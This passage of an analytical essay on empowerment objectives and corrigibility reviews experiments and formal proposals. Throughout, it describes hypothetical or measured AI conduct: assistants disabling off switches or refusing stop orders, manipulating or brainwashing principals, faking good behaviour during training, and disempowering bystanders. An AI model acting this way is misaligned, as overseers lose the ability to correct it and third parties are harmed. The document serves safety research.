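Cannell's reply that limited fuel would make a more patient copilot land doesn't fit the experiment well. Du and colleagues list crashing, running out of time and flying off the screen as the ways to lose, but not running out of fuel. The time limit does give the copilot a reason to land, but that reason comes from the game's reward, which a large enough empowerment bonus outweighs.

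Another result counts against Cannell. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran Du and colleagues' method in the dead-end experiment with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. The assistant left the passage clear at 1 step but blocked it at 3 and 12. In the door experiment, it opened the door only at 3. They suspect the method's proxy was partly measuring the assistant's own freedom of movement. So a longer horizon can stop an assistant from getting in the way, as Cannell argues, but it may not help if the proxy doesn't separate the person's influence from the assistant's.

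### Following the person's lead

Myers and colleagues tested their contrastive method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained by imitation, and the assistant passed it ingredients and dishes. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
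| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the methods it was compared with were weak. Random actions beat AvE in every kitchen and reward inference in two. The same was true in a harder version of the block-moving task, where AvE did worse than random actions once there were more than a few blocks.

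In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant tended to wait for the human cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then add one to the same pot, even when another pot was nearly full. Finishing the nearly full pot might well have produced a meal sooner, but following the cook's lead gave the cook's action more effect. This isn't obedience in the usual sense, because the cook never gave an order. Nobody tested what the assistant would do if the cook made a mistake.

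In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned to coding, which many people already do with an AI. Coding assistants often start well, then write a large block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer intended. Ellis and colleagues wanted their assistant to write the obvious part and stop at the next real decision.

Their rule for finding that point uses a language model's own predictions. It takes a finished program, cuts it at a random place and asks how likely the model thinks the next token is (a token is a short piece of text), then the next two, and so on. The assistant trains on the longest continuation for which

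−log₂ p(continuation | text so far) < η.

The threshold η therefore sets a minimum probability for the whole continuation. This minimum is 80% at η = 0.32 and about 6% at η = 4.

Suppose the model gives each of the next nine tokens a probability of 98% and then reaches a choice it has only a 25% chance of guessing. The nine tokens together have a probability of 83%, and adding the choice lowers this to 21%. With η = 0.32, the training example stops before the choice. With η = 4, it includes the choice and stops before the next similar one, which would lower the probability to about 5%.

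Predictability is linked to empowerment because the information that a programmer's next token gives about the rest of the program can't exceed the token's entropy. Where the text is easy to predict, the programmer therefore loses little influence by letting the assistant write it. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. The assistant may stop for a variable's name, for example, even if the name makes no difference to what the program does. A predictable token can also matter a great deal to the rare programmer who wants something other than the predicted text.

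Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with another language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, in place of a human programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, Gemma could accept or reject a suggestion and then write up to ten tokens. On average, its success rate was 192% higher with assistants trained using the stopping rule than with those trained on continuations chosen without the rule. Gemma had also written the programs in the training data, so at this stage the method had neither learned from nor helped human programmers.

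Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant used the rule with η = 4. The other was the same model without the extra training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

| | With the stopping rule | 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
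| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Average length (characters) | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen people preferred the assistant with the stopping rule and 4 preferred the other, a split that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015). The assistant with the stopping rule made fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them. But they accepted only about 17 suggestions each from it, compared with about 21 from the other assistant. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people also deleted 22% of the text they accepted from it, compared with 16% for the other. This suggests that people preferred it more because it interrupted them less than because it helped them get more done.

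It is also unclear how much of the preference came from stopping at decisions. The other assistant had no extra training on code, so the comparison with people doesn't separate the effect of the stopping rule from that of the training, though the simulated comparison does. At η = 4, the training examples could also continue past a real choice before stopping. People in the pilot study tended to prefer this setting, so they may not want an assistant that stops at *every* decision.

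This assistant leaves more to the person than any of the others. It proposes text, and the programmer can reject it by typing something else. This fits the hope that an empowerment objective keeps people in charge, but the assistant's limited role already kept the programmer mostly in charge. Training taught the assistant where to stop writing, but not how to plan ahead, calculate how much power the programmer had or protect its own ability to help, so the experiment provides little evidence about an assistant that can do those things.

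### An off switch that nobody has tested

None of these experiments combined an off switch, a reason for the person to use it, and an assistant that could resist. Whether an empowerment maximizer stays correctable is therefore untested. Rejecting a line of code is a mild form of correction, but the coding assistant could not prevent it and lost nothing by it. The lander copilot could override its pilot, who had no button for dismissing it. Heitzig and Potham analyze pausing and destroying an AI only theoretically, and their 2026 paper leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.

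The experiments with people were also too short to show much about dependence. Fifteen minutes with a coding assistant is long enough to learn whether people find it annoying, but not whether relying on it would weaken their programming skills. And the experiments measured only the effects on the person receiving help, although *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that such help can disempower a bystander.

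Heitzig and Potham's key-and-door world would be a poor place to test shutdown. Once the robot has opened the door and stepped aside, the person no longer needs it, so the robot has no reason to resist being turned off. Franzmeyer and colleagues' door is better because it closes when the helper leaves the switch. If the leader can reach 8 cells with the door closed and 64 with it open, the helper adds 3 bits to the leader's empowerment for as long as it stays on the switch. Researchers could give the leader a button that turns the helper off permanently, and give the helper a way to disable the button.

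The recalculated off-switch model predicts that in this case, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a working button counted as one more bit, the helper will disable the button unless it expects a press less than about once in 1,400 steps. Researchers could then make the helper break down occasionally in ways the leader can see, and check whether it keeps the button working once it has learned that the leader presses mostly when something is wrong. It would be strong evidence against correctability if the helper still disabled the button, and encouraging if it didn't, though a grid of 64 cells is much simpler than the setting of a capable assistant working with a real person.

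For assistants already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a measure that developers could calculate from records of past sessions. It needs two figures: P, how often people get what they were trying to get, and K, how many of the N listed goals a session satisfies on average, whether or not anyone wanted them. If people are equally likely to pursue each goal, then

P log₂ (P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂ ((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

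is a lower bound, in bits, on how much the outcomes reveal about what people were pursuing. It is zero when people do no better than chance.

Suppose there are eight goals, one of which is to switch the assistant off, and each session satisfies one goal on average. If people succeed 90% of the time, the bound is 2.25 bits. If the assistant then starts ignoring every request to switch off but still serves the other seven goals equally well, the success rate falls to 79% and the bound to 1.66 bits. Developers could tell from the drop that something had changed, but a slight decline across all eight goals could produce the same figure. They would have to count the ignored requests separately to find out that people could no longer switch the assistant off.

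## When helping one person costs another

When several people live or work around an AI assistant, keeping "humans" in control means little until someone specifies which humans. Suppose a household robot's owner tells it to store furniture in the hallway they share with a neighbor. This frees space in the owner's apartment, raising the owner's options from 4 to 8, but it blocks the neighbor's front door, cutting the neighbor's options from 4 to 1. Obeying increases the owner's power by 1 bit, so a robot that maximizes only the owner's power will do it. The owner can reverse the order or switch the robot off, so the robot is both correctable by the owner and obedient to them. But it has no reason to stop if the neighbor tells it to.

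### A bystander in the hallway

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), the first version of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested for this problem in small grid worlds. Each world has a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant that doesn't know either person's goal. The user starts boxed into a corner. Both people earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and they can stand on it at the same time, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's.

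The assistant's abilities differ between four example worlds. It can push and pull nearby boxes in the first, only push them in the second, and move any box without having a body in the third. In the fourth, it can also freeze the bystander for four time steps. Yang and colleagues trained assistants on four measures of the user's options, including an estimate of empowerment and the variance proxy from the spacecraft experiment. The assistants trained on each measure disempowered the bystander in all four worlds.

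In the first world, the assistant pushed a box into the hallway that the bystander needed and left it there, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. In the fourth, it learned to freeze the bystander more and more often. Nobody had rewarded it for harming anyone. The two people couldn't move through each other, so a frozen bystander was probably less likely to get in the user's way.

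Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first world by moving the key and the goal. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. They counted a version if the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell, even slightly, so the total doesn't measure how badly the bystander fared. All 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are variations on one map with a bottleneck. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on a bottleneck, though real homes and hospitals have many.

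Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment removed most of the harm. In one group of layouts, the bystander's empowerment ended 2.08% above its level with a randomly acting assistant. In the rest, it ended 0.59% below, a difference that could be due to chance. The first group is 52% of the 106 layouts according to the main text, but 51 layouts, or 48%, according to the appendix. The bystander also earned more reward than with the user-only assistant, while the user earned less. It's unclear whether the user had to lose anything, since stepping aside would have helped them just as much in the first world.

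### Adding up several people's power

A plain sum of bits still lets a large gain for one person outweigh the ruin of another. In the hallway example, the two neighbors start with 2 bits each. If following the order gave the owner 32 options, the sum would rise from 4 bits to 5, so the robot would block the neighbor's door.

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power differently:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

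where I is each person's power in bits, the sum runs over all people, and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ = 1, each person adds the penalty used in the earlier examples, 1 divided by their number of options. The original furniture order raises the total penalty from ¼ + ¼ = 0.5 to ⅛ + 1 = 1.125, so P falls from 1 bit to −0.17 and the robot refuses. It would refuse the neighbor in the same way if they gave the same order, so it isn't fully obedient to either of them.

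The formula follows from axioms. For example, P must not depend on who holds which amount of power, adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, and moving a bit from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise P. The resulting inequality aversion is mild among people with many options. Heitzig and Potham (2025) note that taking one of many options from someone can be offset by giving two to a person who has equally many, or five to a person who has twice as many.

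An assistant that maximized P would make a poor negotiator. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that already dispute bills or make sales calls on someone's behalf, and argues that such agents should stay loyal to the person they represent. Suppose a tenant with 64 options wants a rent cut that would give them 8 more and take away one of the landlord's 8. The tenant's penalty would fall by 0.002 and the landlord's would rise by 0.018, so the assistant would refuse to bargain. Most people accept that a negotiator may leave the other side worse off, so a loss to someone else isn't always a good reason to refuse.

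Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to divide resources equally in most cases, but not when a share is useless by itself. Suppose two patients need the same medicine and the AI has only one course. A full course raises a patient from 1 option to 8, while half a course does nothing. The penalty is 2 if the AI splits the course and 1.125 if it gives it all to one patient. The AI would therefore treat one patient, but the penalty is the same whichever patient it chooses.

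### A person's last choice

The inequality aversion is strongest when someone is about to lose their only remaining choice. Suppose two people have two options each, for a total penalty of ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option, that person's penalty alone is 1. The other person's penalty stays above zero however many options they gain, so no gain to them can bring the total back down to 1.

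Corollary 4.1 in the 2026 paper extends this to k other people who also have 1 bit each. No gain to them can offset the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, which means one other person when ξ = 1. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 in 2025 for that reason, and they connect it to minimal individual rights.

This right can fail when a third person is involved. If three people have two options each, the total penalty is 1.5. If the AI takes one person's last choice, leaving them one option, and gives the other two people five options each, the penalty falls to 1 + ⅕ + ⅕ = 1.4, so the AI would do it. The right can also fail between two people if the other person starts with fewer options, because the penalty doesn't depend on who had the choice to begin with. If one person has two options and the other has one, the AI can reduce the penalty from 1.5 to 1.33 by leaving the first person with one option and giving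 the second three.

Designers could raise ξ to protect people in larger groups. Protecting one person's last choice against any gain to a million others requires a ξ of about 20. At that value, the AI would also refuse to take one of someone's ten options, however much seven other people with ten options each stood to gain. Heitzig and Potham admit that their inequality aversion may seem extreme, and it could be too strong for everyday trade-offs while still being too weak to guarantee anyone a right.

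### An operator who wants to stop the AI

In the off-switch model, the person who can turn the AI off is also the one who would lose its help. When those are different people, the formula can assign almost no value to a powerful operator's order.

Suppose an operator has 1,024 options whether or not the AI is running, while a thousand residents have 8 options each when it is running and 2 when it is stopped. If a working stop button doubles the operator's options, it lowers the total penalty by 1/2,048. Each step the AI is stopped raises the penalty by ⅜ per resident, or 375 in total. Ignoring discounting, the AI leaves the button working only if it expects to be stopped for less than one step in 768,000. If the operator had only two options, the limit would be one step in 1,500, so the AI would be more willing to let a weaker operator stop it.

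Refusing to stop is right if the operator is threatening to cut off the town unless the residents pay, but it could be disastrous if the operator is an engineer who has found a fault. The AI could still obey the engineer if it treated the order as evidence of a fault. Suppose a faulty AI leaves each resident with one option. If f is the probability of a fault, running has an expected penalty of ⅛ + ⅞f per resident, and stopping has a penalty of ½. The AI should therefore stop if the order raises f above 3/7, or about 43%. The operator's authority plays no part in this decision, so a stranger with an equally good record of spotting faults would have the same influence.

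### People who drop out of the sum

Heitzig and Potham keep the set of people fixed. The formula depends on this because each person adds a penalty above zero, so P would rise if someone dropped out of the sum. For example, three people with 8 options each have a total penalty of ⅜ and a P of 1.42 bits. If one of them died and was no longer counted, the penalty would fall to ¼ and P would rise to 2 bits. The death of the person with the fewest options would raise P the most, because that person adds the largest penalty.

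Heitzig and Potham note only that population ethics and the question of who counts as human may cause difficulties in very large settings. The following calculation applies their formula with ξ = 1 to people who aren't alive. It doesn't appear in either of their papers.

| How the sum treats the dead | Change in penalty when someone with 8 options dies | Change in penalty when someone with 1 option dies |
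|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | −0.125 | −1 |
| Counts them at 0 bits | +0.875 | 0 |
| Counts them at −1 bit | +1.875 | +1 |

The dead must therefore stay in the sum, at a value no higher than any living person's. Zero bits is just low enough to remove the reward for a death, but the AI would then be indifferent to the death of someone with no choices left, such as a patient in a coma. To make every death a loss, the designers must give the dead a negative value. That value also determines how much freedom the AI would take from others to prolong a life. To keep one person with 8 options alive, it would halve the options of up to 6 similar people if the dead counted at 0 bits, and of up to 14 if they counted at −1.

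Births have the opposite effect. If people enter the sum only when they are born, every birth adds a penalty, so the AI has a reason to prevent it even if the child would have a million options. Including possible people from the start, at the same level as the dead, removes that reason. But the AI then has a reason to bring about the birth of every included person who would have at least two options, and someone has to decide how many possible people to include. A compromise is to count the unborn at, say, 3 bits. A birth would then improve the score only if the person would have more than 8 options, but the designers would be deciding which lives are worth starting.

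The same arithmetic applies to anyone the AI stops recognizing as a person. If prisoners or recent immigrants had little power, leaving them off the list of people would raise P at once. The list therefore has to be outside the control of both the AI and anyone who wants it to ignore these people.

### Who may correct an AI that serves everyone

Some designs avoid conflicts over authority by naming one principal, as *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) does. An AI that runs a town's services has no obvious single principal. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that represent different people, notes that nobody can impose a resolution when no one has authority over the others. The parties have to agree, follow a policy they accepted beforehand, or go to an arbiter they all recognize. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models one assistant with several users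 and gives each user a priority weight and a level of authority, but someone outside the model has to supply both.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. P can't reflect this distinction because P depends only on how much power people have. If a mayor and a burglar had equal power, exchanging their positions would leave P unchanged.

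Goal-counting power undervalues voting as a way to decide whether to stop an AI that serves everyone. Suppose 1,001 residents decide by majority. The AI averages over what the other residents might want, so it may treat each of their votes as a coin toss. A resident would then get the result they vote for about 51.3% of the time. With ζ = 2, and counting only the result of the vote, that gives them log₂(2 × 0.513²), or about −0.93 bits. If nobody can stop the AI, it certainly keeps running and each resident has 0 bits, so by this measure they are better off without the vote. Compared with having no way to stop the AI, each resident gains 0.17 bits from a vote among three people but loses 0.08 from a vote among five.

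Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that could fix this by counting the power of groups as well as individuals. A united town can bring about either result, so the vote would add a full bit to the town's power as a group. But the designers would have to decide which groups count and who belongs to them, which are much the same questions people argue about when they dispute a government's legitimacy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concludes more generally that AI systems need better mechanisms for settling competing interests and distributing authority.

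A fair formula can still be useful within such a mechanism. For instance, Heitzig and Potham's limit on long-term power would often stop a mayor from using the AI to cut off a neighborhood's water, though large enough gains elsewhere could permit it. Someone other than the AI has to decide who the mayor is and who can dismiss them.

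## Aiming directly at the power to correct

For an empowerment maximizer, a person's ability to stop or repair it counts as only a small part of everything the person can do. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making that ability the AI's entire objective. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, he and Potham describe models "whose overriding objective is empowering designated human principals to guide, correct, and control them".

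Besides having a working off switch, a corrigible AI should help its principals find and fix flaws in its design, reasoning and past actions, and warn them about consequences they haven't foreseen. The principals must also be able to correct it freely, so an AI that secretly controls them isn't corrigible even if it accepts every correction they make.

### Power over the AI itself

A household robot that maximizes its owner's empowerment might spend a spare hour after its errands earning the owner money, because money lets the owner do more. A corrigible robot, as Harms describes it in online comments on his proposal, would use the hour to look for ways to empower its owner and to keep its own aims from diverging from the owner's. For instance, it might check its records for mistakes and report them.

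An AI that aimed to keep people in control would also guess less about what they want. In one of Harms's examples, Alice sends her AI out for groceries, and a sale leaves it with money to spare. It knows from her blog that ice cream cheers her up, and that she is sad. An AI that aimed to satisfy her preferences would probably buy some, while one that aimed to keep her in control would more plausibly bring back the change and tell her about the sale. Harms expects obedience to emerge from this objective without being part of its definition, because following instructions is one of the main ways to keep a person in control.

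Harms argues that corrigibility must be the AI's only goal. The older plan was to make an AI corrigible and also give it a useful goal, such as curing cancer, but the useful goal would still give it the usual reasons to resist correction. Harms adds that the two goals would always compete for resources, because an AI could spend any time or money on becoming more transparent or cautious instead of on making paperclips. Someone would therefore have to decide how much of one goal the AI should give up for the other. An AI whose only goal is corrigibility would make paperclips only because its principal asked for them.

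Harms also hopes that developers could miss the target slightly and still recover. An AI that is nearly corrigible might help its makers fix whatever is missing, whereas an AI with nearly the right values might resist further change. He has since become less confident. Two AIs can be almost equally corrigible and have very different internal designs, so the last improvement might require building a new system instead of adjusting the old one. Developers could also run out of warning signs while flaws remain. An engineer who stops an engine from rattling can check the repair with a test drive, but developers can't safely test a very powerful AI by releasing it. One reviewer replied that these are problems with current ways of training and testing AI, not with Harms's target. That is fair, but anyone who pursued the target soon would have to use those methods.

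In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Harms called the project "extremely dangerous" and said he would much rather people slowed down and didn't build such a machine. He is its main advocate, but he presents it as the least bad option for people who are going to build powerful AI anyway. The summary published with the interview describes the resulting agents as "amoral" and reports that effectively nobody works full-time on corrigibility.

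### Whether the world follows a person's orders

Harms also tried to write the objective as a formula. His measure of power compares what happens when a person acts on their own values with what happens when they act on someone else's. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, at random. Then

power = average of [ v(outcome if the person holds v′ but acts on v) − v(outcome if the person holds v′ and acts on v′) ].

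Both outcomes are scored by v. The first term is high if the world responds to an action that serves v, even though the person doesn't actually hold v. This separates the influence of people's actions from the influence of what they want. The second term sets the zero point, so someone whose actions make no difference has no power.

Harms illustrates this with a queen named Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favorite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%. The table gives her power for these particular values, with goal-counting power (ζ = 2, no discounting) added for comparison.

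| What the servants do | How often she gets pizza | Harms's measure | Goal-counting power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 64.5% | 31 | 0.32 |
| Always bring what she orders | 90% | 57 | 1.28 |
| Ignore her orders and read her face | 100% | 0 | 1.58 |

In the last row, Alice always gets what she wants but has no power by Harms's measure, because nothing depends on what she orders. Channel capacity also gives her no power there, for the same reason. Goal-counting power is highest in that row, since she would get any food she wanted. Harms's measure therefore captures part of what makes a person the one in charge, which goal-counting power misses. If Alice decided not to follow her cravings, the servants in the last row would still satisfy them.

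Harms draws v and v′ from a fixed distribution that favors simple values. If he drew them from the AI's beliefs about Alice's actual values instead, the AI could raise the score by making her values more random. Fixing the distribution removes that incentive, but it would not stop an AI that only maximized power from changing her values to make her more powerful.

### Changing the person instead of the world

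Byrnes describes an AI that spends Monday brainwashing someone to be power-hungry. The hoarding problem explains why it might do this. In the example of a person about to choose permanently among eight options, letting them choose now scored 0 bits and keeping every option open forever scored 300. If the AI spent one period brainwashing them, during which they could do nothing, and then kept the options open forever, it would score 297.

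An AI has this incentive if it uses the person's actual goals to predict what they will do. Heitzig and Potham's assistant doesn't estimate those goals, so it gains less by changing them. But its model of people includes their habits and beliefs, which it can change.

They acknowledge that the AI might mislead people about one another. For example, two neighbors might each have 2 options alone and 8 if they pool their tools, but each lends only if they believe the other will. If the AI truthfully reports that each distrusts the other, neither lends. If it tells each of them that the other has already agreed, both lend, and their combined power rises from 0 bits to 2. Both may be glad, and the false claim becomes true. But the AI has decided what they believe, and it would be equally willing to deceive them about something they needed to know to correct it.

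Harms points out that an AI that aims to help its principal get what they want might also manipulate them, by making them want something easy to provide, such as paperclips. His measure of power does rule out simply forcing people's choices. If pizza were the easiest food to serve and the AI forced everyone to order it, people's orders would no longer depend on their values. The two terms in his formula would then cancel, and people's measured power would be zero.

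To protect the values themselves, he multiplies the power that an AI adds by a measure of how little it changes them:

corrigibility = (power with the AI's plan − power if the AI did nothing) × similarity.

Similarity compares the values a person would probably have under the AI's plan with those they would probably have if the AI did nothing. One version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Similarity is 1 if the plan doesn't change the person's likely values and approaches 0 as the change grows.

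Suppose someone would be 80% likely to put family before work if the AI did nothing, and only 20% likely under a manipulative plan. Similarity is then 0.44. If an honest plan adds 20 units of power, the manipulative one scores higher only if it adds more than about 46. This is a real deterrent, but a large enough gain in power can still outweigh it. The formula also ignores how the AI changes someone's mind. A philosophy course that moved the person from 80% to 60% would reduce the score by 10%, as would a drug with the same effect. Harms regards this as a serious fault, because people often want help improving their values.

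The comparison with doing nothing creates further problems. One commenter on Harms's proposal asked how the world and people's values would develop if the AI really did nothing. Harms had noticed that the principal would probably switch off a useless AI and build another. If the replacement would have brainwashed the principal, the first AI could raise its similarity score by doing the same. The commenter also noted that the AI couldn't protect its principal from manipulation by others, since they would have succeeded if it had done nothing. Harms agreed and added that if the AI had built a fortress to keep manipulators out, it couldn't let the principal use it.

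Harms suggests imagining the AI doing nothing only for a moment, such as the next minute, so that the comparison is with what the person values now. The AI could then help defend them. But it would lose almost nothing by manipulating the person slowly. If the comparison covers one day at a time, an AI that moved the person from 80% to 20% in a single day would lose 56% of that day's score. If it moved them by one percentage point a day for 60 days, it would lose no more than about 0.03% of any day's score. Harms mentions adding a penalty for manipulating past and future versions of the principal, but he doesn't work it out.

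Another commenter suggested giving each instruction an approved amount of influence. A request to learn philosophy, for example, would allow about as much influence as a teacher normally has. Harms liked the idea but imagined a propagandist who pays AIs to brainwash their principals. An AI could use the approved influence to promote the propagandist's message instead of teaching. The method of influence would therefore have to be normal too.

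These exchanges led Harms to concede that his formula requires the AI to develop at least a rough understanding of human values so that it can avoid disturbing them. Designers still don't have to specify those values in advance, which is part of corrigibility's appeal. A corrigible AI also shouldn't protect its own idea of what a person's values ought to become. If someone wishes they enjoyed exercise but doesn't trust an AI to rewire their brain, Harms thinks the AI should leave their brain alone, even if the distrust is unjustified.

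### A minus sign and a problem with time

Harms warned from the start that his formula was wrong, and about a year later he found a much worse fault than those he had listed. The formula subtracts a second term, which describes the normal case in which people act on their real values. An AI can therefore raise the score by making that term as low as possible.

Suppose there are ten possible sets of values. Each assigns 100 to its own favorite outcome, 0 to the favorites of the others and −100 to a ruined world. An AI that always obeys gets an average score of 90 on this measure of human power. A second AI can tell what people really value. It obeys orders that don't match their values but ruins the world when orders do match, and it scores 180. Since people mostly ask for what they want, maximizing this measure would produce a disaster.

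Dropping the second term removes the incentive to ruin things. But if an order is ambiguous, the AI would then have reason to accumulate power for whatever most people might want until someone clarifies the order. Harms also considered a more complicated repair and concluded that the formula is useful mainly as a warning. He notes that few people had checked his mathematics and that nobody else seems to have noticed the fault.

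Even without the sign problem, the AI might refuse to shut down. In the version with one command, it waits for the principal's command and stops if told to. It doesn't shut down early, even if it already knows the principal wants it to stop, because it then couldn't respond to a different command. But if the score averages over many days, shutting down today deprives the principal of an obedient AI on every later day. If obeying today is worth as much as the AI's help on an average later day, the AI obeys only if today carries more than half the total weight. Proposition 10 contains the same conflict, so replacing general power with power over the AI doesn't remove it.

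Harms's answer is to give nearly all the weight to what the principal wants now, so that a new command would replace an old one. The AI would then be much more willing to stop, though it might also be worse at long projects. He would rather train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior than on any formula, because he trusts people to recognize manipulation in a concrete case more than he trusts an equation to define it. He would start with narrow, familiar tasks and train the AI to be passive everywhere else.

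### Keeping shutdown safe and informed

Carey and Everitt propose a standard that doesn't rely on measuring power. It is called shutdown instructability, and it requires obedience, vigilance and caution. They prove that a system that meets it preserves human autonomy and avoids harming its user.

If the person lets the AI continue, vigilance implies that continuing is at least as good for them as stopping. If continuing would be worse, they ask it to stop and it obeys. Either way, they do at least as well as if they had stopped it, and caution ensures that stopping isn't harmful. The AI doesn't need to know the person's values, because people with different values would stop it in different situations.

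For example, suppose an AI works well 90% of the time, which is worth 10 to its user, and otherwise develops a fault that would make it worth -200 to them. Stopping the AI is normally worth 0.

| What holds | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|
| All three conditions | 9 |
| The AI ignores half of the requests to stop | −1 |
| The user notices only half of the faults | −1 |
| Stopping the AI costs the user 150 | −6 |

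An empowerment maximizer can fail each condition. It fails the obedience condition if it disables its pause button, and the vigilance condition if it persuades people that pausing is dangerous. The interpreter that never taught the newcomer the language fails the caution condition, because switching it off leaves the newcomer helpless. Since all of these behaviors can raise the AI's score, designers can't expect it to meet the conditions by default.

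Carey and Everitt also analyze Turner's non-obstruction, which requires only that an AI leave people no worse off than they would be without it, for any of a wide set of goals. A sufficiently helpful AI could meet that standard while ignoring its off switch. The standard would be even easier to meet if people had become so dependent on the AI that switching it off today would be terrible. Caution prevents such dependence by requiring that stopping the AI be safe.

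Vigilance is the hard part, because people don't always know when an AI is making things worse, and this becomes harder to judge as its work becomes more advanced. The definition also depends on what the person knows, so an AI could meet the condition by informing people well, but if nobody can understand the problem, it might fail however well it explains. Carey and Everitt's standard therefore describes a safe arrangement between a person and an AI more than a property designers can build into the AI alone.

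### Ranking correction above the task

Designers can also keep a useful goal and rank it below the safety objectives. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gives an AI five separate objectives, in this order:

- defer to people,
- preserve their access to the off switch,
- tell the truth,
- have a low impact,
- do the task.

The low-impact objective builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an AI for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. It therefore discourages the AI from gaining power for itself, which an empowerment objective doesn't do. Nayebi proves that the ranking gives exact corrigibility in a single round of an off-switch game in which the players don't see everything, and extends the guarantees to many steps.

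Large gaps between the weights enforce the ranking. Suppose each objective gets a score between 0 and 1, and designers want a change of 0.01 in one objective to outweigh everything ranked below it. If the task has a weight of 1, low impact needs a weight of just over 100, truthfulness about 10,000, switch access about 1 million and deference about 104 million. In Proposition 10, adding 10 bits to someone's power leads the AI to disable the switch. With these weights, the same 10 bits give it no reason to do so, because that help counts only toward the task.

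As with Salge and Polani's three measures, a strict ranking could keep the AI from ever getting past the top objective. Nayebi's scheme avoids this only if the AI can fully satisfy the higher objectives. It plausibly can if deference means obeying the switch when someone presses it. But Harms argues that an AI can always find another way to be more corrigible. If he is right, the AI either never starts the task or satisfies only a narrower version of corrigibility, which may leave gaps.

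Manipulation is the most likely gap. Truthfulness would stop the AI from telling the neighbors that each had already agreed to lend, but an AI can also mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. Harms worries more generally about securing these properties one at a time. He thinks an AI that wanted only to be easy to shut down might pretend to be non-manipulative during training if this protected its goal, and start manipulating people once that was safe.

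Nayebi also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit guarantees the other. A corrigible robot can do harm by obeying an order to poison a river, and a robot that isn't corrigible can do good by ignoring its off switch and finishing a successful operation. This weakens Heitzig and Potham's defense of an AI that resists shutdown only when resistance increases human power. Even if they are right that people benefit, the AI isn't corrigible, so people who want both properties must ask for both.

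### Empowerment as a limit

Heitzig and Potham suggest a hybrid in which the AI helps its principal but never lets people's long-term power fall. With the penalties used so far, it may take an action only if

expected total penalty after the action ≤ today's penalty / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is what the total would be if everyone's power stayed at today's level forever. This limit protects bystanders, whom a corrigible AI with a single principal may ignore. The household robot would refuse to block the neighbor's door, but it could still learn its owner's tastes and cook what they like.

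But the limit also keeps people from using up their own options. Suppose someone has 64 options, eight of which are houses they could buy. Buying one rules out the other seven and leaves them with 57, so their penalty rises by about 12%. The assistant must refuse to help unless the purchase gives them new options to make up for the loss. Designers could let the penalty rise by up to 15%, but if the assistant measures each increase from the current level, ten increases of 15% would reduce 64 options to about 16. If it measures them all from the starting level, buying the house uses up most of the increase the person is ever allowed.

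The table compares how the four designs would respond to the order to block the neighbor's door and to a request to stop an AI that other people rely on.

| Design | Order to block the door | Request to stop | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms's corrigible AI | Obeys, probably after a warning | Stops | Protection from a principal who means harm |
| Shutdown instructability | Not covered | Stops | Uses in which people can't tell when to stop it |
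| Nayebi's ranked objectives | Depends on how it defines low impact | Stops | Useful work that conflicts with a higher objective |
| Empowerment as a limit | Refuses | May refuse | Some orders that use up options |

One natural design applies the limit to ordinary orders but exempts any order to stop or correct the AI. The robot would then protect the neighbor's door and still let its owner switch it off. But people may also want to correct the limit itself, perhaps because it won't let them buy a house. If the limit covers that request, the AI must refuse whenever it expects a looser rule to reduce people's power, so they can't fix a badly chosen rule. If the request is exempt, the owner can order the robot to drop the neighbor's protection and then order it to block the door. Designers could avoid both outcomes by requiring the neighbor's consent or an independent decision before anyone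 changes the limit, which would give people other than the owner some of the power to correct the AI.
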